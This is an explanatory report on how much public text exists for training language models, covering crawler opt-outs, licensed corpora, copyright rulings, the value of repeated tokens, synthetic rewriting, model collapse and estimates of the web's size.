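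Such deals mean that the usable web differs from one developer to another. The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others.

### Why the blocked pages matter more than their number suggests

Large sites block AI crawlers much more often than small ones. In April 2024, 3.4% of the randomly sampled domains in *Consent in Crisis* blocked at least one AI organisation, compared with 26.5% of the 2,000 largest and 38.4% of the 100 largest. Because large sites also hold more text each, the blocked share of tokens is higher than the blocked share of domains.

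Blocking also varies by type of site. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 4.0% of shopping sites refused GPTBot, compared with 34.2% of 3,668 news outlets. Among outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check scores high for factual reporting, the share was 55.4%, compared with 3.7% among those it scores low. A crawler that obeys every refusal therefore loses a larger share of reliable news outlets than of unreliable ones.

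More than 20% of the pre-2024 tokens that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled from FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web text, came from pages that Common Crawl may no longer fetch. Fan and colleagues put the loss at only 8% of the same dataset. The estimates probably differ mainly because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled only pages on the million most visited sites, which excludes most of the small sites that rarely block crawlers. They also checked about seven months later than Fan and colleagues.

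So far the losses haven't lowered the average quality of crawled text, at least as FineWeb-Edu's classifier measures it. The share of FineWeb tokens that score at least 3 rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. But the classifier gives higher scores to educational writing, so it could miss a loss of news. The share of tokens from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% in FineWeb's first release from 2020 to 0.26% in one from 2025.

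Obeying robots.txt makes little difference to the total supply of text. It removes 8% of a fixed stock, and with demand growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, that loss brings forward the date when the text runs out by five or six weeks. Obeying terms of service as well could remove 45% of the text and bring the date forward by about nine months.

### What compliance costs a model

Fan and colleagues measured the effect of respecting opt-outs by training pairs of models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In each pair, one model used all of FineWeb-Edu, and the other used only documents from sites that didn't refuse AI crawlers. To see what would happen if every news publisher opted out, they trained a third model without the articles of 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4% of the tokens.

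| Training text | Average of ten benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Without sites that refuse AI crawlers | 42.8% | 32.0% |
| Also without news publishers | 42.6% | 31.8% |

The second model's small lead comes from one test, Winogrande, where it scored 5.3 points higher. Without that test, the model trained on all documents is ahead by 0.3 points. Neither difference is large enough to mean much.

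Medicine was the exception. The team took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with and without the blocked medical sites. Including those sites raised its score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and its score on a test of public health and science facts from 44.5% to 46.9%. For a model trained on only 90 billion tokens, adding the medical sites didn't improve the PubMedQA score and raised the other by 0.6 points. Adding blocked news sites or blocked mathematics and science sites made no consistent difference to either model.

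News may matter so little because other sites repeat the facts. Models trained without the blocked sites still did slightly worse on questions about New York Times articles, answering 27.5% correctly, compared with 28.9% for the model trained on everything. They also reproduced less of the newspaper's wording.

These experiments test whether the blocked text is better than the rest, but not whether a developer would have too little text without it. All three models in the table trained on the same number of tokens, from a dataset with more than enough for each. A small model can also store few rare facts, so a larger one might lose more without the blocked text, a question Fan and colleagues leave open.

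### Training only on openly licensed text

A stricter policy is to use only text whose licence clearly allows reuse or whose copyright has expired. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) collected 8 terabytes of such text. At the English ratio of about 4.8 bytes a token, that is roughly 1.7 trillion tokens before filtering, although part of it is program code, which has a different ratio. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 models of the same size, which had trained on the same amounts of mostly unlicensed text.

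This is good evidence that open text can match ordinary web text over a short training run. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. Meta trained its successor of similar size on 15 trillion tokens, and nobody has collected that much openly licensed text.

*Common Corpus* (2025) is a multilingual collection of about 2 trillion tokens, which its creators consider enough only for small models. Under the compute-optimal rule, however, 2 trillion tokens would suffice for a model with 100 billion parameters. Training it would still take only about 1.2e24 FLOP, roughly an eight-hundredth of the compute of GPT-6 Astra. Developers who overtrain would run out of tokens with a much smaller model. The collection also probably overlaps with the Common Pile, so their sizes can't simply be added together.

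Other languages have much less openly licensed text. *German Commons*, which Gienapp, Schröder and colleagues released in 2025, has about 154 billion tokens in German. That is at most about an eighth of the 0.94 trillion German words that ELMOD kept from Common Crawl.

Licence labels can also be wrong. People sometimes repost work they don't own under an open licence, so collectors have to check where the text came from, which makes openly licensed datasets slow to build. These datasets leave out many pages whose authors would be happy to share them, because the pages carry no licence.

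### What the courts have decided

US developers mostly rely on *fair use*, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Two federal judges in California applied it to language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge ruled that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, but added that such copying would often be illegal.

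Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the piracy claims, about $3,000 a book, received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on case summaries from its competitor Westlaw. The court held that this wasn't fair use but distinguished the tool from generative AI.

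None of these decisions removed web pages from the supply. The settlement penalised how Anthropic obtained books, and the ROSS ruling concerned a direct competitor. A decision against OpenAI in the suits by authors and news publishers, including The New York Times, could have a much larger effect. Those suits were still pending in November, as the Authors Alliance notes in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

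It is also unclear whether US law protects the technical barriers themselves. Google sued a company for scraping its search results, using a law against circumventing copy protection. A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but left Google free to refile, Techdirt reports.

In the European Union, a refusal has more legal force. The 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for *text and data mining* (automated analysis of large collections), unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For online text, the reservation has to be machine-readable, so a line in robots.txt that is only a request in the United States can make copying unlawful in the EU. Scientific research organisations have a separate exception that rights holders can't opt out of. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting reservations.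 The directive doesn't specify what happens to copies made before the rights holder opted out, which include much of Common Crawl's archive.

### The arguments on each side

Publishers object to having to opt out at all. Digital Content Next argues in its letter that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so a crawler should need permission before it copies anything. Publishers also say that AI products take their readers. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic has fallen by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories of site, though their figures don't separate the effect of AI from other causes. A publisher that loses its readers will pay for less new writing, which would shrink the future supply of text.

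Developers and their supporters reply that learning from a text differs from republishing it. Fan and colleagues cite the Library Copyright Alliance, a group of US library associations, which says that training is generally fair use and that infringement occurs when a model's output is too similar to a protected work. Common Crawl adds that researchers in many fields depend on its archive.

Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who work for the advocacy group Public Knowledge and the licensing organisation Creative Commons, worry that large AI companies can pay for exclusive deals while researchers, archives and small developers are left with what publishers haven't closed. Techdirt reports that more than 340 US local news sites already limit the Internet Archive's access. Several large publishers had done so earlier because they feared AI companies would take articles from the archive.

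Fan and colleagues' results weaken both developers' and publishers' claims about general web text. If a model does just as well without a thousand news publishers, developers can't easily argue they need those articles for pretraining, and the publishers can't expect a high price for that use. Medical publishers have a stronger position, because their text improved the model and other sites didn't make up for the loss.

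## Getting more from the same text: repetition and rewriting

Developers who run short of new text can train on the same text several times or have a model rewrite it. Two passes over a dataset help almost as much as one pass over twice as much text, and four help about as much as one pass over three times as much, or slightly more. Further repeats quickly lose value and can make a large model worse. Rewriting can speed up training, but it adds few new facts.

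### What a repeated token is worth

A model that trains on a passage again has already learned part of it, so the second pass teaches it less. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, turned this idea into a formula. They assumed that each repeat loses a fixed fraction of the value of the one before. Adding up the values gives a geometric series, which they approximated as:

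effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value, which the team estimated at 15.39 from its experiments. With few repeats, the formula gives nearly U × (1 + R), so repeated tokens count almost as much as new ones. As repeats increase, the result levels off at U × (1 + R*), so repetition can make a dataset worth at most about 16.4 times its size.

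Take 8 trillion tokens, about the size of Olmo 3's web pool, and train on them four times, so that R is 3:

8 + 8 × 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) ≈ 29.8 trillion

The model processes 32 trillion tokens and learns about as much as it would from 29.8 trillion fresh ones.

| Epochs over 8 trillion tokens | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 trillion | 8 trillion |
| 2 | 16 trillion | 15.7 trillion |
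| 4 | 32 trillion | 29.8 trillion |
| 8 | 64 trillion | 53.0 trillion |
| 16 | 128 trillion | 84.7 trillion |
| 40 | 320 trillion | 121.3 trillion |
| No limit | no limit | 131.1 trillion |

The formula is based on more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, trained on samples of C4 for up to 1,500 epochs. In one set of runs, Muennighoff and colleagues fixed the model's size and the number of training tokens, then replaced more and more of the fresh text with repeats. Their largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, had a loss only 0.5% higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion. Smaller models' scores on 19 language tasks stayed about the same with up to four epochs and began to fall with more.

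Another set of runs kept the text fixed at 100 million tokens and increased the number of parameters and epochs. The lowest loss came with 20 to 60 times as many of both as the compute-optimal rule prescribes, which took about 7,000 times the compute. A single pass therefore leaves a lot unlearned, but extracting the rest takes far more compute.

They also tried using program code to make up for the shortage of text. Replacing up to half of the English text with Python code didn't lower scores on language tasks, so a developer could double a dataset by adding code and then train on it for four epochs.

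The 0.5% difference in loss corresponds to a lot of text, because loss falls very slowly as data grows. By the team's own loss formula, it is equivalent to training on about a sixth fewer fresh tokens, while the repetition formula predicts 7% fewer. The repetition formula also can't describe a model that gets worse with more epochs, and the team left most such runs out when fitting it.

### When repetition does harm

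A model that trains on the same text too often starts to *overfit*. It memorises the text, and its predictions on new text get worse. Larger models do this sooner because they have more capacity to memorise. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for this to the Chinchilla formula. The simplest version is:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

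The first three terms treat repeated tokens as new. The last term grows with the number of repeats, R, and the number of parameters per unique token, N/U. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the constant P to their runs. Once they put back most of the runs that had got worse, even this version matched Muennighoff's published results better than Muennighoff's own formula did.

The two formulas lead to different advice. Muennighoff and colleagues found that extra parameters lose value faster than extra epochs, so they recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues recommend the reverse at high compute, and they tested it. With 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP, Muennighoff's formula called for 950 million parameters and seven epochs. The fullest version of the new formula called for 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model did better, with a perplexity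 of 17.7 compared with 19.3. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.)

The most direct measurements come from Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*. They trained models of each size on different amounts of fresh text, then looked up how much fresh text would have given the same loss as a repeated run. In their main set of runs, tokens in the second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh token. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to one half at this point:

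epochs = 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

Under the newer formula, the average value of a token falls to half that of fresh text after about 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about 10 epochs at 300. Under Muennighoff's formula, this takes about 25 epochs, so the older formula probably overestimates the value of repeated text beyond the first few epochs.

The new measurements also lower the estimated value of the 8 trillion tokens seen four times. In four-epoch runs with 1 billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong found that a repeated token was worth, on average, 0.81 of a fresh token for a model with 59 million parameters and 0.59 for one with 1 billion. At those rates, four epochs over 8 trillion tokens would be worth between 22 and 27 trillion fresh tokens instead of 29.8 trillion.

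Model size affects the best number of epochs most when the text is fixed. When every model trained on the same text, the best number fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. When Chai and Xiong gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number hardly changed. Frontier developers are closer to the fixed-text case, because their models grow much faster than the web does.

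Under the compute-optimal rule, a 1e27 FLOP training run needs 58 trillion tokens, or just over seven epochs on 8 trillion. That is past the half-value point of 5.5 epochs, which is also roughly where loss stops improving in Chai and Xiong's fitted model, however much compute the developer adds. A dense model trained in the usual way on 8 trillion tokens would therefore stop improving at around 6e26 FLOP. This figure is very rough, because 8 trillion tokens is more than 5,000 times the unique text used in that part of their analysis.

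Training on one portion of the data several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the same repeats over the whole run. Repeating a few documents many times was also worse than repeating many documents a few times. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an extreme case from 2022, in which Hernandez and colleagues repeated 0.1% of the training data 100 times and made the model significantly worse.

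### How Olmo 3 repeats its best pages

Ai2 repeated good pages more often than mediocre ones. Ettinger and colleagues compared two ways of taking 250 billion training tokens from a pool of 1 trillion. An ordinary quality filter keeps the best quarter and uses each page once. The alternative uses several copies of the best 5%, then adds single copies of the next-best pages until the total reaches 250 billion. For instance, three copies of the best 5% fill 150 billion tokens and leave room for the next 10%. Training on the version with repeats produced a better model.

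For each of the 24 topics in the real dataset, Ai2 drew a curve that sets how many copies of a page to include based on its quality. If the curve's average is 2, the topic supplies twice as many training tokens as it has unique ones. Ai2 chose each curve to match the topic's planned share of the mix and the total length of training, with at most seven copies of any page. In one example, the best 5% of pages reach that limit.

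By Muennighoff's formula, seven copies of a page are worth almost six fresh pages of the same quality, so the repetition loses little. Chai and Xiong's results suggest a greater loss, because the repeats are concentrated on a small part of the text. Ai2 set the limit of seven by experiment. Repeating the best pages makes sense as long as they are much better than the pages they displace.

### Changing the training method

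Developers can also change the training method so that a model tolerates more repetition. Techniques that limit memorisation are called *regularisation*. The most common is *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Training keeps restoring the parameters for patterns that occur throughout the text, while details the model saw only once tend to fade.

Most developers set weight decay at 0.1, a value that suits a single pass over plentiful text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked what setting would be best if text were scarce and compute were unlimited. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens. With the usual setting, the largest model did worse than a model less than half its size. With weight decay of up to 3.2, every increase in size improved the results. Extrapolating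 the trend to an infinitely large model gave a loss of 3.43.

They then trained several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and data order, and averaged their predictions. This *ensemble* helps because each model learns somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models reached a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. Standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the loss predicted for a combination of larger models, larger ensembles and strong weight decay.

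An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run, since every member has to process each query. Kim and colleagues therefore trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement. They also tested ensembles on mathematical text, where training repeatedly on 4 billion tokens gave better results than ordinary training on 73 billion.

The factor of 5.17 is a limit for unlimited compute, and 200 million tokens is one forty-thousandth of 8 trillion. Kim and colleagues themselves project that the gain will persist with more text. Their result on weight decay has the best independent support, since Lovelace and colleagues found that a weight decay of 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

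### Diffusion models and the replies

A more radical proposal is to replace models that predict text from left to right with *diffusion language models*, which learn by filling in randomly hidden words using the text on both sides. Each epoch hides different words, so the same passage gives the model a different prediction task.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 standard autoregressive models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. They fitted Muennighoff's formula to the diffusion models and got an R* of about 500, compared with about 15 for standard models. For the diffusion models, repeated text remained almost as good as fresh text for up to 100 epochs. However, in single-epoch comparisons that they cite, diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute as standard models to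 reach the same loss.

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar advantage at a larger scale. A diffusion model with 1 billion parameters learned about as much from 500 million unique tokens as a standard model did from 1.5 billion. Ni, Liu and colleagues also trained a diffusion model and a standard model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens of Python code. The diffusion model overtook the standard one on coding tests.

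Critics replied that the standard models in these comparisons had too little regularisation. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained 600-million-parameter models for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. The diffusion model averaged 48.1% across six benchmarks, compared with 46.8% for the standard model. But a standard model with *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reached 51.3%. Hiding random words in a standard model's input gave nearly the same result as full diffusion.

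Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, gave both kinds of model the stronger weight decay that Kim and colleagues recommend. These losses are for models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens.

| Model | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model is clearly ahead with the usual setting and about equal to the standard model with the strong one, because its calculated loss is an upper bound and its true loss may be a little lower. Xu and colleagues got similar results at two other sizes. They also found that hiding random words can still help a standard model slightly, by as much as having about 1.3 times the unique text.

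Ni and colleagues maintain that adding noise and dropout to a standard model narrows the gap with diffusion models but does not close it, which conflicts with Gao's result. However, two teams have matched or beaten diffusion with a well-regularised standard model. Diffusion's remaining advantage is probably small, and developers can get most of the benefit without the extra compute.

Mixtures of experts may perform poorly when trained on repeated data. When Ni and colleagues trained standard models for 96 epochs on 1 billion tokens, a mixture with 8 billion parameters, of which 1 billion were active, did worse than dense models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. It is therefore unclear whether Chai and Xiong's formula should use total or active parameters. Reflection AI's Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active, and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the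 *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For a model like this, repeated data would lose half its value after about 14 epochs if only active parameters count, but after about 7 if all parameters do.

### How rewriting works

Developers can have a language model rewrite a page instead of repeating it word for word. They give the model the page and an instruction, such as to summarise it, turn it into a lesson or write questions that the page answers. A rambling forum post about kettles might become the question "How do you remove limescale?" and a three-sentence answer. One page can yield several versions in different styles. Developers then discard faulty outputs and mix the rest with ordinary web text.

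Maini and colleagues popularised rewriting web pages in 2024 under the name WRAP. Until then, most synthetic training text came from large models writing from scratch. Cosmopedia, for example, contains 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories that an open model wrote about chosen topics. Rewriting needs only a small model, because the facts are already on the page. It also keeps the variety of the web, whereas a model asked to write freely tends to repeat subjects and phrases.

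Rewriting is now a normal part of training. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC includes 1.9 trillion rewritten tokens. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese retailer JD.com that trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, including Common Crawl pages rewritten as questions and answers. In the model's *mid-training*, a later stage that uses selected text, over 60% of the tokens were synthetic. In Olmo 3's mid-training mix, about 58 billion of 100 billion tokens are synthetic. Both figures include exercises and worked solutions as well as rewritten pages.

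Editing a page takes less compute than rewriting it. In *UltraX* (2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues used a large model to clean sample pages and software to convert its changes into commands such as "remove lines 3 to 7" or "replace this phrase". They then trained a small model to issue such commands. Because its output is short, the small model runs much faster than one that reproduces the whole page, and it has less opportunity to change the meaning. To test the method, they trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens from each of five web datasets. The edited text gave the best average score on every dataset, with relative gains of more than 2% on several.

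### How much rewriting helps

*BeyondWeb* (2025) is the broadest comparison of rewritten datasets. It comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation, and compares the company's own rewritten text with three public kinds of synthetic text and with RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset. The public synthetic text was mixed with RedPajama, which made up 60% of each mix. The 1-billion-parameter models were trained on 1 trillion tokens, and the 3-billion-parameter models on 180 billion. Scores are averages over 14 benchmarks.

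| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 50.7% | 53.5% |
| With WRAP questions and answers | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| With Cosmopedia | 52.2% | 55.8% |
| With the best of Nemotron-CC's rewritten text | 54.3% | 58.8% |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4% | 60.8% |

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb needed 23 billion tokens to match the score that one trained on RedPajama reached after 180 billion, so training was 7.7 times as fast.

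Most of that gain may come from better source pages rather than from rewriting. DatologyAI rewrote a carefully selected part of DCLM, so BeyondWeb started from much better pages than RedPajama. Nemotron-CC's rewritten text also came from high-scoring pages. The WRAP row is the fairest test because its rewritten pages came from RedPajama. They raised the score by 1.8 points at both model sizes.

Rewriting can also make use of pages that a strict quality filter would discard. In 2025 Nguyen and colleagues did this with a method called ReWire. Adding the rewritten pages to filtered web text raised the average score on 22 tasks by 1.0 point for a model with 1 billion parameters, 1.3 points for one with 3 billion and 2.5 points for one with 7 billion.

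Moonshot AI compared rewriting with repetition while developing its model Kimi K2. It trained an early version of the model on encyclopedia text in three ways, then tested it on short factual questions. The model answered 23.8% correctly after ten epochs on the original text, 27.4% after ten epochs on a single rewritten version, and 28.9% after one epoch on each of ten rewritten versions. All three runs used about the same amount of training, so rewriting helped the model learn facts more than exact repetition did.

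Gains in specialised subjects can look much larger. Ettinger and colleagues had a model rewrite mathematical web pages, then briefly trained Olmo 3 further on 5 billion tokens of the rewritten pages and 5 billion of ordinary web text. Its score rose by 18.5 points on MATH, which tests competition problems, and by 27.4 on GSM8K, which tests school word problems. But they didn't compare this with training on the original pages, so much of the gain may come from training on mathematics rather than from the rewriting.

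Poorly designed rewriting achieves little. DatologyAI found that when text was scarce, having a model continue web pages was only slightly better than repeating them. Rewriting pages in styles that are rare on the web helped more. For example, only 2.7% of web text is conversational, although people mostly use language models in conversation. Adding conversational text helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off, and long training runs needed many kinds of rewriting.

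In 2025 Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to find the best proportion of synthetic text. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, but in the larger runs a mix of one third rewritten and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as web text alone.

### Model collapse

If models train on text that other models wrote, errors could build up from one generation to the next. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a 125-million-parameter model. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of them, and trained the next model on those continuations. After nine rounds, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this build-up of errors *model collapse*.

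Training a new model on an earlier model's output can lose rare content, because a finite sample leaves some of it out. Suppose a fact occurs in one of every 1,000 documents that a model generates. A sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of not containing it. A new model trained only on that sample can't learn the fact or pass it on. Over many rounds, unusual content disappears and the output becomes more uniform.

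In this experiment, the synthetic text replaced the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, the damage was much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues then showed, also in 2024, that collapse can be avoided by keeping all the earlier text and adding the new text to it. For a simple linear model, they compared how the error grows over n rounds:

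replacing the text: error = n × first-round error

adding to the text: error ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × first-round error

The error grows without limit if synthetic data replaces the original data in each round, but it never exceeds 1.64 times the error of the first round if the synthetic data is added instead, because each new batch is then a smaller part of the total. In small language models, the loss likewise rose from round to round when synthetic text replaced the original and stayed stable when it was added.

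The web is much closer to accumulation. Models now write or edit between a tenth and a third of English pages, but people keep writing too, and Common Crawl still has the pages from before 2022. A sudden collapse is therefore unlikely, though a gradual loss of rare facts and unusual styles is more plausible, especially if developers rely on text that models write from scratch. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse when they trained models on rewritten web pages, but mixes that included textbook-style text written from scratch produced some of the patterns the theory predicts. They tested only one round of training on synthetic text, so the result doesn't rule out slower damage over many rounds.

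### Does rewriting add information?

A rewritten page can contain only information from the original page, information the rewriting model learned from its own training text, and mistakes. Rewriting therefore adds no new facts about the world to the total text that developers have collected. It may add facts to a particular dataset if the rewriting model learned from text that the dataset lacks.

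Most of the benefit of rewriting seems to come from making existing information easier to learn, rather than from this transfer of knowledge. If the transfer mattered most, larger rewriting models would probably produce much better training text, since they know more. *BeyondWeb* reports a clear gain from using larger rewriting models up to 3 billion parameters, but very little between 3 and 8 billion. Simple summaries of web pages also worked as well as Cosmopedia's textbooks, even though a much larger model wrote those from its own knowledge.

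Easier text should help because a summary has more facts per token than a web page, and because several wordings of a fact help a model learn the fact itself instead of one particular sentence. Kim and colleagues found that a model can even reach a lower loss by training on text written by another model of the same size that learned from the same data. This text added no new facts.

Synthetic text can add information when something outside the model checks it. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, JD.com had a model solve science and engineering problems and kept only the solutions that matched a known answer or the majority of several attempts. A known answer shows which solutions are right, which the model may not have known on its own. A majority vote is weaker evidence, since a model can repeat the same mistake. Running code provides a similar check, but most history, news and everyday advice has no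 equivalent.

Rewriting can make a fixed stock of text last longer, but nobody yet knows by how much. The published gains are in benchmark scores and training speed. None of these experiments produced an estimate of a constant, like R* for repetition, that would convert rewritten tokens into an equivalent number of fresh ones.

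## Estimating how much public text exists

The indexed web probably holds 50 to 100 trillion distinct tokens of text good enough for training, in all languages, though the true number could be several times higher or lower. People more often quote 300 trillion, which also counts the benefit of training on the same text several times. That figure comes from the 2024 version of the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, who estimated the total stock of text by counting web pages and, separately, by counting internet users.

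### Counting pages

The *indexed web* is the set of pages that search engines list. To estimate how much text it contains, Villalobos and colleagues used this formula, plus a factor for yearly growth:

tokens = pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

| Input | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 billion to 1,200 billion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 bytes |
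| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Result | 510 trillion tokens | 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion |

The figure for text per page comes from Common Crawl, where the average rose from about 6,100 bytes in 2013 to 8,200 in 2021. The number of bytes per token depends on the kind of text. With GPT-4's tokenizer, a token averages about 4.4 characters in ordinary web text but 2.3 in mathematics exercises.

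Multiplying the central estimates gives 250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 = 438 trillion tokens, about a seventh less than the published 510 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues instead ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value for each input and applied the formula. They assumed each input follows a *log-normal* distribution, in which a value twice the median is as likely as a value half the median.

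If log-normal distributions fitted the inputs perfectly, the simulation would also give 438 trillion tokens. But two of the intervals are lopsided around their central estimates. The median of a log-normal distribution is the geometric mean of the ends of its interval, which is 3.2 rather than 4 for bytes per token (2 to 5) and 346 billion rather than 250 billion for pages (100 to 1,200 billion). Distributions fitted only to the ends would give about 770 trillion tokens, so distributions fitted to both the ends and the central estimates could easily give 510 trillion. The growth factor may also have added a little. The difference between 438 and 510 trillion is small compared with the published interval, whose top is 16 times its bottom.

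The same formula gives 131 trillion tokens for the 75 billion different addresses in Common Crawl, in line with the published estimate of 130 trillion [100 to 260 trillion]. Li and colleagues started from 240 trillion tokens, a higher count because it includes repeat captures of the same address.

### Sizing Google's index

Google doesn't publish the size of its index, but it does report roughly how many results it has for a search. Van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder (2016), in *Estimating search engine index size variability*, used these counts to estimate the total:

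pages in index = results for a word ÷ share of sample pages that contain the word

If a word occurs on 1% of the pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 3 billion results for it, Google's index has about 300 billion pages. Van den Bosch and colleagues averaged the estimates from 28 words, ranging from "and" to rare ones such as "reticular". The method works only if the sample resembles the collection being measured. When they tested it on collections of known size, its estimates were within 4% for Wikipedia and for a set of web pages, but 126% too high for New York Times articles.

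The researchers ran the searches almost every day for nearly nine years. In November 2014 the estimate for Google fell below 2 billion pages, and six weeks later it was 45.7 billion. The web can't have grown that fast. Twenty of the 24 system changes that Google announced coincided with a jump in the estimate. Search engines also often estimate the number of results from part of their index instead of counting them all.

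Villalobos and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100 words, using RefinedWeb as the sample. Their estimates had a median of 250 billion pages and a mean of 330 billion. The median is about five times the older series' peak of 49 billion. They attribute most of the difference to Google's API, which reports about twice as many results as its website. The remaining factor of about 2.5 could be due to growth, the different sample or changes at Google.

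RefinedWeb is an English dataset, so English words are more common in it than on the web as a whole. The method may therefore miss many pages in other languages. Villalobos and colleagues note a similar uncertainty about Common Crawl. About 45% of its pages are in English, but by one outside estimate English makes up 20% of web content. They calculate that the lower share would make the total at most 2.25 times as large.

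Better evidence on the size of the index comes from the US government's antitrust case against Google. A government lawyer asked Pandu Nayak, who worked on Google's search engine, whether the index held about 400 billion documents in 2020. Nayak replied, "I don't know the specific number, but maybe" (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). His answer only weakly confirms the number, but the lawyer presumably took it from Google's own records. With 400 billion pages, the formula gives 700 trillion tokens.

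### Counting people

The other method starts from the people who write the text:

total text = text uploaded in 2024 × sum over all years of (internet users that year ÷ internet users in 2024)

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. Assuming that the average user writes the same amount every year, they estimate that the total for all years is 3,100 trillion tokens [1,900 to 5,200 trillion], or about ten years of uploads at the 2024 rate. They left out text written by AI.

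The amounts per user come from platform statistics. For example, Facebook's 3 billion users each write about one post and five comments a month. At 60 tokens per post and 26 per comment, that is 190 tokens per user per month, or about 7 trillion a year for the whole platform. The team's estimate is 10 trillion a year.

The published interval is almost certainly too narrow. The team estimated how much text closed platforms hold by taking the amount on individual platforms and scaling it up by each one's share of web traffic. The totals ranged from 140 trillion tokens using Reddit to 3,000 trillion using Facebook. The team expects these estimates to be right only to within a factor of ten.

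Most of the 3,100 trillion tokens aren't public. The team estimates that closed platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion. The method therefore gives only a rough upper limit for the public web and can't confirm the figure of 510 trillion.

### What the 300 trillion means

Villalobos and colleagues made two adjustments to turn the raw stock into an *effective stock*:

effective stock = raw stock × share good enough to use × value of repetition

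They assume that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough for training. This range is a judgement based on two studies, neither of which leads directly to the 40% upper limit. The builders of RefinedWeb filtered out about 30% of their text, which would leave 70%, and Marion and colleagues got their best model from 10% of the original text.

For repetition, the law of Muennighoff and colleagues allows a gain of up to about 15 times, but only with a very large number of epochs. Villalobos and colleagues cut this to 5, and their summary of the forecast gives a range of 2 to 5 times. Taking the middle of each range on a log scale, 20% and 3.2 times, gives:

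510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.2 ≈ 326 trillion

The published estimate is about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

| Quantity | Tokens |
|---|---|
| All text on the indexed web | 510 trillion |
| Distinct text good enough for training | about 100 trillion |
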